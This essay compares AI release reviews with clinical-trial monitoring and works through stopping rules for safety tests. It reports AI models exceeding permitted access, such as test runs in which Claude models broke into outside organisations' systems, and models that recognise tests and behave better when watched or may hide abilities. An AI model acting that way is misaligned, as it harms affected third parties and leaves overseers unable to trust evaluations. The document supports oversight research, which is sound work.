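Three bodies outside the developers' management can stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the European Commission and, in practice, the US Commerce Department. Only OpenAI's committee has a standing role before release, and its members have closer ties to the company than the FDA would accept on a clinical trial's data monitoring committee. The Commission is independent of the developers, but they do not routinely need its approval to release a model. Commerce has shown that it can halt a model but has not made clear what standard it would use to do so again. The outside experts who know most about testing these models can only advise.

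| Body | What it sees | Who pays | Advise | Delay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Leaders' briefings, test results and Transluce's full report | OpenAI must supply its resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer (2025 policy) | Internal evaluations and safeguards | Anthropic | They decide | Yes | Yes |
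| Google DeepMind's governance body (2025 framework) | Safety cases | Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the company |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Transluce takes no fee; the others' terms vary | Yes | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet specified | Presumably the company that hires them | Yes | No | No |
| Planned industry standards body | Not yet specified | Not announced | Probably | None announced | None announced |
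| State of California | Published frameworks and incident reports | The state | Yes | No | No, but it can fine |
| European Commission | Documents and, if needed, the model | The EU | Yes | No routine approval | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| US Commerce Department | Not public | The US government | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes, as in June 2026 |

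## Where the comparison with clinical trials holds and where it fails

Anyone who wants to model a release check on trial monitoring relies on an argument with seven premises:

1. Harm appears during testing, as events that somebody can count.
2. The testers have a comparison group.
3. They test the same thing that people will use.
4. It behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
5. A refusal prevents the harm.
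6. The reviewers have time to look.
7. Experts agree on what counts as harm.

If all seven held for AI, a release check could copy a DMC's methods almost unchanged. Medicine falls short on some of the seven too, so the comparison depends on how much further AI falls short.

### What drug approval assumes

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, made a closely related comparison when he asked in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) whether an agency like the FDA could license AI models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) develops the argument. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because the regulator can veto the product, firms have a reason to run the tests properly.

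Such a system depends on conditions that drug regulators can usually take for granted:

| Assumption | Drugs | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A registered molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known firms | Sponsors that register their trials | A few large developers, but many companies that adapt their models |
| Measurable risk | Familiar harms, with rates from large samples | Some harms that nobody has seen, with no agreed probabilities |
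| Observable testing | Trials in regulated hospitals | Tests inside the company, some of them poorly documented |
| Observable development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell openly | Large training runs need visible amounts of computing power, but smaller projects may escape notice |

Carpenter uses basic probability to explain the problem of measuring risk. If two harms cannot happen together, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their separate chances. Suppose a drug kills 2 patients in 10,000 through liver failure and 3 in 10,000 through heart attacks. Its total risk of death from these causes is 5 in 10,000. This sum is useful only if the list of harms is nearly complete and somebody has counted how often each one occurs.

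Insurers also need to know how much each event costs. In a simple insurance model, the total harm by time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y<sub>N(t)</sub>

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. Past cases of liver damage provide estimates of both the number and the cost. For an AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to use.

Carpenter also warns of the "Lucretius problem", assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. He proposes "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps with AI's help, work out in detail harms that have not yet occurred. Banks' stress tests do something similar, but those before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator could also take the exercise too far by assigning an infinite loss to one imagined disaster, because no benefit could then justify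 a release.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are that regulators would struggle to enforce testing and restrictions, and that there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think experience could overcome both.

### Counting the harm

Some harm from AI does appear during testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

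Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 session records found three of them. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, among records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

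Three incidents in 141,000 sessions is about one in 47,000, whereas AISI's rate was about one in five. Neither figure predicts how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use, because the sessions differed in models, tasks and internet access. A trial's death rates are easier to interpret because both arms have similar patients and the investigators follow them in the same way.

The worst harms are harder to test for, because testers cannot let a model help with a real biological attack to see whether it succeeds. They measure the model's abilities instead. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that such tests show only the least a model can do. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more difficult tasks.

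The FDA approves some drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth in place of survival. Carpenter suggests that researchers might develop surrogates for AI catastrophes, perhaps from how easily people can get past a model's safeguards. But in the CAST trial, premature heartbeats were a surrogate for the risk of death, and the drugs that suppressed them killed patients. Researchers discovered this by counting deaths, and they cannot check a surrogate for AI catastrophes the same way without waiting for catastrophes to happen.

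### Finding a comparison group

Nobody can compare a world that has a new AI model with an identical world that does not. Even if a developer gave the model to a random half of its users, the other half would not be a clean control group, because a user with the model could hack someone without it. Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because most drugs affect only the people who take them.

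In the laboratory, however, AI testers can make better comparisons than doctors, because they can run the same model on the same task a thousand times and change one detail. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

Developers also compare each new model with their earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the models' pre-release tests. In these tests, they showed slightly more misaligned behaviour, meaning actions against the aims or values the developer intended, than Claude Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5.

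Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether it is better or worse, but not whether either is safe. The VIGOR trial, which had no placebo group, had a similar weakness. If each model is slightly worse than the last, every one might pass even as the total decline becomes large. A release check should therefore also compare new models with a fixed reference, such as an older model or an absolute limit.

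### Testing the version that people will use

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable, which has strict safeguards on biology and hacking, to everyone, and offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted customers. Reviewers need to test both, because testing Fable measures what the public can easily do with the model, while testing Mythos gives a better idea of what people could do if they got past Fable's safeguards.

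The model may also change between the test and the release. METR (2026) based its summary for Mythos 5.2 on observations from 23 September of an early version, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. After release, users connect a model to new tools, and other companies may retrain it. Carpenter points out that a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. If it counts too many, its overstretched inspectors will miss dangers, but if it counts too few, dangerous versions will escape review.

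Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. They approve a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others, as they did with encainide and flecainide.

A release check could similarly approve one configuration of weights, safeguards, tools and permitted users, and require another review if the developer changed it substantially. The developer can enforce those limits only while it hosts the model.

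### Models that recognise a test

Clinical trials blind patients and doctors because what they know can affect the results. The drug doesn't need blinding, since it acts the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so testers would have to keep it from telling a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

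These scores show what models can recognise when someone asks, which may be more than they notice unprompted. They do not show whether models act on it. Several other findings bear on that question:

- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's own figures from its behaviour audits. In 43% of sessions with Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.
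- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling Fable 5.2 that the task was a test reduced its rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used only one task.
- In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker described editing a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when researchers removed passages about being tested, and decreased when they added such passages.
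- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that points the other way. When models said that they were being tested, it had little effect on what they did.

These results may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it, and the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 suggests that newer models may react more when they do recognise one. Reviewers who always told Fable 5.2 that peralice's task was a test would have seen about a fifth as many shortcuts as it took when it wasn't told.

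Reviewers have already lost evidence because models appeared to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, explaining that the model had often said it recognised the scenarios and that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

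Training can make the problem worse. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from saying it was being tested 20% of the time to saying so 80% of the time during the later stages of training. The test scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used to train it.

Testers can run each task with and without signs that it is a test and report the difference. They can also compare the results with records of real use. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. These steps help reviewers judge how much to trust a good result, but they don't restore the trial's assumption.

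A bad result can mislead too. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and a model told this may behave more recklessly than it would with a customer. Reviewers should still investigate such a result before dismissing it, because these incidents affected real systems.

### What a refusal can prevent

If the FDA refuses a drug, the sponsor can't sell it, and the supplies left in storage pose little danger. An AI model, by contrast, may already be doing important work when reviewers first consider its release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that during pre-release testing the models helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

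Use inside the company may carry more risk than use outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that misalignment the company knows about, or that appears only in some situations, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use within Anthropic than through outside use. A check that begins at release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face.

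A refused model can also be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell note that nobody is likely to seize a failed drug and put it to another use, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run it. Another company may also release a similar model, and a check at one AI developer cannot prevent that, whereas a drug regulator can refuse every seller in its country.

Refusing to release a model does nothing about risks within the company, so the best response is to add earlier checks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that people can control an irreversible decision only by intervening beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI already review models before using them internally. A release check would still be useful, because refusing public access makes it harder for criminals to use the model.

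A no-go decision matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Merck could withdraw rofecoxib, and patients eventually used up or threw away the pills they had. In June 2026 the US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models because they ran on computers under the company's control. Copies of published weights don't wear out, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

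A DMC can let a trial continue and reconsider at the next meeting, but reviewers who approve the publication of a model's weights cannot undo the release. They should therefore require stronger evidence than for a hosted release and test what skilled outsiders could make the model do after retraining it, since retraining may remove the original safeguards.

### Time to look

Anthropic published these models within five months:

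| Models | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, while a trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) often has six months or a year between meetings. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own.

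AI tests can produce results much faster than clinical trials. A heart trial may need years for enough patients to die or recover, while a developer can run thousands of test sessions at once. The slow part of AI testing is human judgment, which more computers do little to speed up. Reviewers still have to notice an odd result, ask for another test and argue about what it means.

The developer also chooses the release date, so a shortage of review time isn't inherent to AI. Reviewers with a veto can refuse to approve a model until they have finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build a model and how long reviewers get to check it. Outsiders could then see whether checking was falling behind.

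Experience with drugs suggests that releasing an AI system before finishing its tests would be risky. A maker has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### Agreeing on what counts as harm

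Doctors agree that death is a bad outcome, but the committee for the oestrogen trial still split over whether to keep exposing women to a known risk of stroke. With AI, experts may disagree even about whether a test result is good or bad. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or help criminals exploit them, and its score on a test of that skill doesn't show which group will benefit more.

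Developers and their critics also do not share a definition of acceptable risk. Collman and colleagues examined five companies' safety frameworks published up to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept with safeguards in place. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The following month Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress tests of alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic was rating its own models and Hubinger was considering AI as a whole. But Anthropic attached no number to "low", so a reviewer cannot tell what level of risk would be too high.

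Reviewers can agree before seeing the results which abilities would require a refusal or stronger safeguards, even if they can't settle every dispute. Anthropic does this for biological and chemical weapons. One threshold is whether a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a higher one is whether it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first but not the second. Outsiders who dispute that judgment know which thresholds it was based on.

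### The case for licensing anyway

Supporters of licensing can answer Carpenter and Ezell with the history in their own papers, which shows that drug regulation began before regulators could measure every risk. In 1906, the US government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not to approve them beforehand. Congress required a safety review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Pharmacology and trial statistics developed alongside these rules. Carpenter writes that medicine took a century or more to understand most of a drug's risks well and attach probabilities to them. If regulation helped to make those harms measurable, the lack of good measurements for AI is a weak reason to postpone regulating it.

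A licence requirement would also change how developers behave. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would gather on its own, so the firm runs more tests. Firms also want a good reputation with an agency that will judge their next product. This incentive could be especially strong in AI, where a company may need several approvals a year.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge another argument for acting early. Regulators often learn from disasters, but the most severe AI disasters might be hard to recover from. The risk of such disasters may call for strict rules from the start.

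This reply makes a good case for creating a body with a veto, but it doesn't show that the body could already judge catastrophic risk well. AI testers can't study a catastrophe as directly as pharmacologists could study dangerous doses by poisoning animals. More testing will help only if the tests reveal something about how models behave in real use, which is in doubt because models may recognize when they are being tested. A licensing body would have to spend its early years improving the tests as well as applying them, and admit openly when it could not tell whether a model was safe.

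### What carries over

The lessons about institutions carry over best because they depend on how people behave when they have money or reputations at stake. The statistical methods need more adjustment, and relying on observed harm, as trials do, does not work for catastrophes.

| Practice in trials | Does it carry over? | Use in a release check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without financial ties to the sponsor | Yes | The same rule, applied to developers and their competitors |
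| A charter agreed before the first look | Yes | Written thresholds for refusal, including a rule for tied votes |
| Full data and prompt reports of deaths | Yes | Access to failed tests and prompt reports of incidents |
| Boundaries that allow for repeated looks | After changes | A limit on false positives when developers retest a model until it passes |
| A comparison group | After changes | Earlier models and a fixed reference, with tests that allow for recognition |
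| Continuing until enough harm has appeared | Only for minor, reversible harms | Staged release of hosted models |

The last difference affects who should bear the burden of proof. A DMC lets a trial continue by default, which makes sense when it can count early injuries and intervene before many more occur. If the first serious injury could be a catastrophe, the default should be to hold the model back until the developer has made a convincing case for release. Reviewers would then sometimes delay a safe model, and people would go without its benefits during the delay.

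## Stopping rules for AI safety tests

A release check that holds a model back by default needs a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. In a drug trial, the starting hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and the sponsor has to produce evidence against it. But people usually assume that the drug causes no extra harm until the difference in side effects between the arms is too large to attribute to chance, so a small trial can make a dangerous drug look safe.

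AI tests can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, sees no harmful response and concludes that there is no evidence of danger. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time would pass all 100 tests 37% of the time. It would pass a set of 20 tests 82% of the time, so running fewer tests makes the model look safer.

Reviewers can reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and allowing its release only if the tests provide strong evidence against that. They would then refuse release if the developer ran too few tests. The FDA did something similar in the LIGHT trial, when it required Orexigen to rule out a doubling of cardiovascular risk. Safety cases, which are common in nuclear power and aviation, also assume that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier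 AI*, 2024).

The reviewers have to set the failure rate that counts as "unsafe" above zero, because no amount of testing can prove that a model never fails. In the examples below, a model is unsafe if at least 1% of its responses are harmful. That limit would be far too lax for severe harms, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Retesting until a pass

When a model fails a test, the developer normally patches it, perhaps with further training or a new filter, and tests it again. Some patches work, but suppose these do nothing and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each independent round by luck. The chance that it fails ten rounds in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

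| Rounds allowed | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

This is the problem of repeated looks at a trial again, and it grows faster here because the rounds are independent.

Drug factories have had the same problem. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that inspectors found firms retesting failed samples until they passed, then disregarding the failures. FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it "unscientific and objectionable". It tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. The original failure still counts if an investigation finds no laboratory error.

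Averaging the results can hide a failure too. In one FDA example, a drug must measure between 90% and 110% in a laboratory test. The first result is 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the first result was right. If seven retests had all been near 99%, the firm might have been justified in releasing the batch after a full investigation.

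A patched model, unlike a retested batch, is a new product, so its results may improve because the patch worked. Reviewers can therefore give each version its own test while limiting the total chance of error across all versions. They also need new prompts each time, because if the developer knows the old ones, a patch may fix little more than the model's answers to them.

New test data can be hard to get, especially in medicine. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied how developers of medical software could safely reuse the same data. They assume each modification is unacceptable unless the test shows otherwise, and the developer learns only whether it passed. Over ten rounds of testing, a developer could test any of 1,023 different modifications, depending on which earlier ones passed. Dividing a 5% error limit equally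 among them would make each test extremely strict. Instead, their method transfers an approved modification's share of the error limit to later ones and accounts for similarities between versions. In their experiments, this approved substantially more good modifications than earlier methods while controlling the error rate.

Yes-or-no feedback protects the test data, but to make a model safer, developers need to know what went wrong. In a release check, testers would do better to describe each failure fully and then write new prompts for the next round.

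In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated "bio-creep", the gradual decline that can occur when reviewers compare each version only with its predecessor. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies, but policies that controlled the error rate across versions reduced it without blocking many good updates. Even with a fixed limit such as 1%, reviewers need to control the total error across versions.

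### A test that can stop at any time

Reviewers don't have to choose the number of tests in advance if they keep a running score of the evidence for safety. Suppose the score starts at 1 and compares a harmful response rate of 1%, the lowest rate that counts as unsafe, with a rate of 0.1%, which the developer hopes to show.

A clean response has a probability of 0.999 if the rate is 0.1% and 0.99 if it is 1%. Each clean response therefore multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A harmful response is ten times less likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.1. After n tests with k failures, the score is

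E = (0.999/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ

The reviewers allow release when the score, E, reaches 20. A failure divides E by ten, and it then takes about 254 tests without a failure to return E to its earlier value.

| Failures | Clean tests needed for release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 332 |
| 1 | 586 |
| 2 | 840 |
| 3 | 1,095 |

For example, 200 clean tests bring the score to 6.1. A failure on the next test cuts it to 0.61, and the model then needs another 386 clean tests to pass.

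The threshold of 20 limits the error to 5% because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. For a model with a harmful-response rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the score can rise or fall but stays at 1 on average. A gambler who can't go into debt can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states this as the optional stopping theorem, usually attributed to the mathematician Joseph Doob.

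At most 5% of such models can ever reach a score of 20 and pass, even if reviewers check the score after every test and continue for as long as they like. This result is called Ville's inequality. If more than 5% reached 20, reviewers who stopped whenever that happened would have an average score of more than 0.05 × 20, or 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Models with a rate above 1% are even less likely to pass, because their average multiplier is below 1.

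A fixed z threshold of 1.96 does not protect against false positives when testers can check the results any number of times. An e-process is a score that does. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate a language model's average risk from selected test cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses them to choose a model's settings, starting from the hypothesis that the risk at each setting exceeds a limit.

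Being able to stop a test at any time requires few extra prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a fixed test needs 299 clean prompts to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. The sequential test needs 332. But a single failure ends the fixed test, so a good model with a harm rate of 0.1% would fail it about 26% of the time. The same model would eventually pass the sequential test, after about 445 prompts on average.

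A model with a failure rate of 0.5% is below the limit and therefore acceptable, but it has only about an even chance of ever reaching 20 because its occasional failures tend to cancel its progress. Reviewers who want to approve such models should compare 1% with a closer rate, such as 0.5%, and accept a longer test.

After a patch, the score has to return to 1, since clean results from the old version are little evidence that the new one is safe. To keep the total error at 5%, reviewers could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. The required scores would then be 40, 80, 160 and so on. With no failures, the first version would need 408 clean tests, the second 485 and the third 561, with each later version needing about 77 more than the one before.

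If a developer argues that a small patch does not justify restarting the safety tests, reviewers can check whether the patched model behaves differently from the original. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test for this that remains valid whenever it is stopped. But the test's starting hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so reviewers should not treat a short test that finds no difference as proof that the old results still apply.

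### Adaptive auditing

The sequential test assumes a steady supply of similar prompts, but skilled testers usually pursue a weakness when they notice one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs to count.

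The auditor keeps two scores. The first measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes. The second reverses the burden of proof by measuring the evidence against the hypothesis that the auditor's search will find a failure mode. The audit ends when either score reaches 20, with a failure if it is the first and a pass if it is the second. The second score can only start to grow after an agreed number of tests, because until then the auditor may not have had time to find a failure mode.

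In one experiment, the researchers simulated a system that performed badly on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors that learned from earlier answers took longer, but detected the weakness much more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

The researchers also audited a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes to show that the system was unreliable.

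The method limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 5%, no matter when the auditor stops. But a pass means only that this auditor's strategy will not reliably find a failure mode. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed faulty systems, and their verdicts were mathematically correct because their strategies were unlikely to find the fault. A pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and reviewers have to establish that separately.

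The 5% minimum creates another gap because requests for help with biological weapons make up far less than 5% of ordinary use. A system could answer all of them and still pass. Auditors could narrow the gap by restricting the audit to questions about dangerous pathogens, where such requests would be more common.

### Optstop

AISI has developed a free tool called optstop to reduce the cost of testing. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to run each task. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), optstop instead monitors a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or when more tests barely narrow it.

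Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, and the evaluators ran them all while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores would have differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 percentage points. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends this "shadow mode" to evaluators who want to check the savings before letting the tool stop real tests.

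However, optstop ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, whether that estimate is reassuring or alarming, so it doesn't determine whether a model is safe. In Pilditch's experiment, the interval had to be less than five percentage points wide, which is much too coarse to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from 1%.

Optstop has a safeguard for rare successes, which matter if the task is dangerous. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is and so keeps testing longer. The nine main settings did not test this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

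A narrow interval also does not guarantee a low error rate. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch justifies stopping early with the Bayesian view of stopping rules, which does not provide the limit on false passes that a regulator needs. A regulator could still use optstop to save computing power on broad measurements of ability, and use what it saves for sequential tests of the most dangerous behaviour.

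### What a clean record leaves open

If a model passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had.

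No failures in 3,000 tests therefore still allows a rate of 0.1%. If people used the model 100 million times, that would mean 100,000 failures. Kaur gives the number of clean tests needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at various rates:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Harmful responses in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
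| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1,000 |

Kaur examined eight widely used test suites. Seven had enough prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, could not rule out 0.1%. Counting failures is impractical for catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating that directly would take about 30 million years of use without such an event.

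These calculations also assume that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Testers often write many variations of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of groups of 25 variations, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group. By Kaur's approximate correction, they provide about as much information as 880 independent prompts. A clean result would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.34%, a limit more than three times as high as for 3,000 independent prompts.

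Prompts written by testers are also not a random sample of what users ask. Kaur compared two collections of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The failure rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the tests. Kaur's comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, which matter more for catastrophic risks. A determined attacker will also keep trying until something works, whereas the rule of three treats each prompt as a separate attempt.

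Better tests can help more than a larger number of weak ones. Kaur imagines a team of experts whose attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Two independent failures would multiply the evidence by 81, well above the threshold of 20. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, each failure would multiply the evidence by only 1.5, and the reviewers would need eight independent failures to pass the threshold.

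An expert's 100 linked attempts count as one attack, not 100 independent tests. To estimate how often the attack works, the team also has to try it on models known to be dangerous. Kaur found that developers often build such models but rarely report the results. Even those results may overstate how well the attack works if the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

### Setting the threshold

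A 5% error limit is a convention, and reviewers need a reason to choose it over 1% or 0.1%. They can derive a limit from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause. Let D be the loss from needlessly delaying a safe model, H the loss from a disaster, and p the probability that releasing the model leads to one.

If the reviewers release the model, the expected loss is p × H. If they refuse, they lose D only if the model would have been safe, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. They should refuse when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means when

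p > D/(D + H)

If a disaster would be 99 times as costly as a needless delay, they should refuse when its probability exceeds 1%.

To connect this with the sequential test, suppose that a model with a harm rate of 1% would certainly cause a disaster and one with a rate of 0.1% would not. If the reviewers initially think the two equally likely, the score they need is simply H divided by D:

| Cost of disaster compared with delay | Refuse if the probability of disaster exceeds | Clean tests needed |
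|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.8% | 332 |
| 100 times | 1% | 509 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 764 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 1,527 |

Assuming a worse disaster adds few tests, but testing for a lower harm rate adds many. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.01% with a score of 20, reviewers would need about 3,300 clean tests instead of 332. Even in the 332-test case, reviewers who began by thinking the model nine times as likely to be unsafe as safe would need nine times as much evidence, or about 243 more clean tests.

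When a danger is rare, what reviewers believed before the tests may determine their decision. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful response are only about 1.3 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.05% as from one with a rate of 0.1%, so two reviewers who disagreed strongly before the tests would still disagree after them. The probability of disaster also depends on things the tests don't measure, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and whether other defences would stop them.

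Somebody also has to choose D, the cost of a delay, and H, the cost of a disaster. A developer is badly placed to do so. It bears much of the cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a disaster, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion and a disaster $1 trillion. Society should refuse to go ahead when the probability of disaster exceeds about 0.1%, but a company worth $100 billion that considered only its own losses would set the limit at about 1%.

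A regulator may err in the other direction, because people would blame it for a disaster that followed an approval but might never learn which patients a delayed model would have helped. Setting H to infinity, the mistake Carpenter warned against, would set the threshold at zero.

The formula can expose such choices by showing what a limit implies. For an event that kills exactly 1,000 people, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million implies that a year's needless delay is less harmful than about one ten-thousandth of a death. That might be reasonable for a model that only writes advertisements, or if people think a mass disaster is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, but it would be hard to defend for a model that could speed up the development of medicines.

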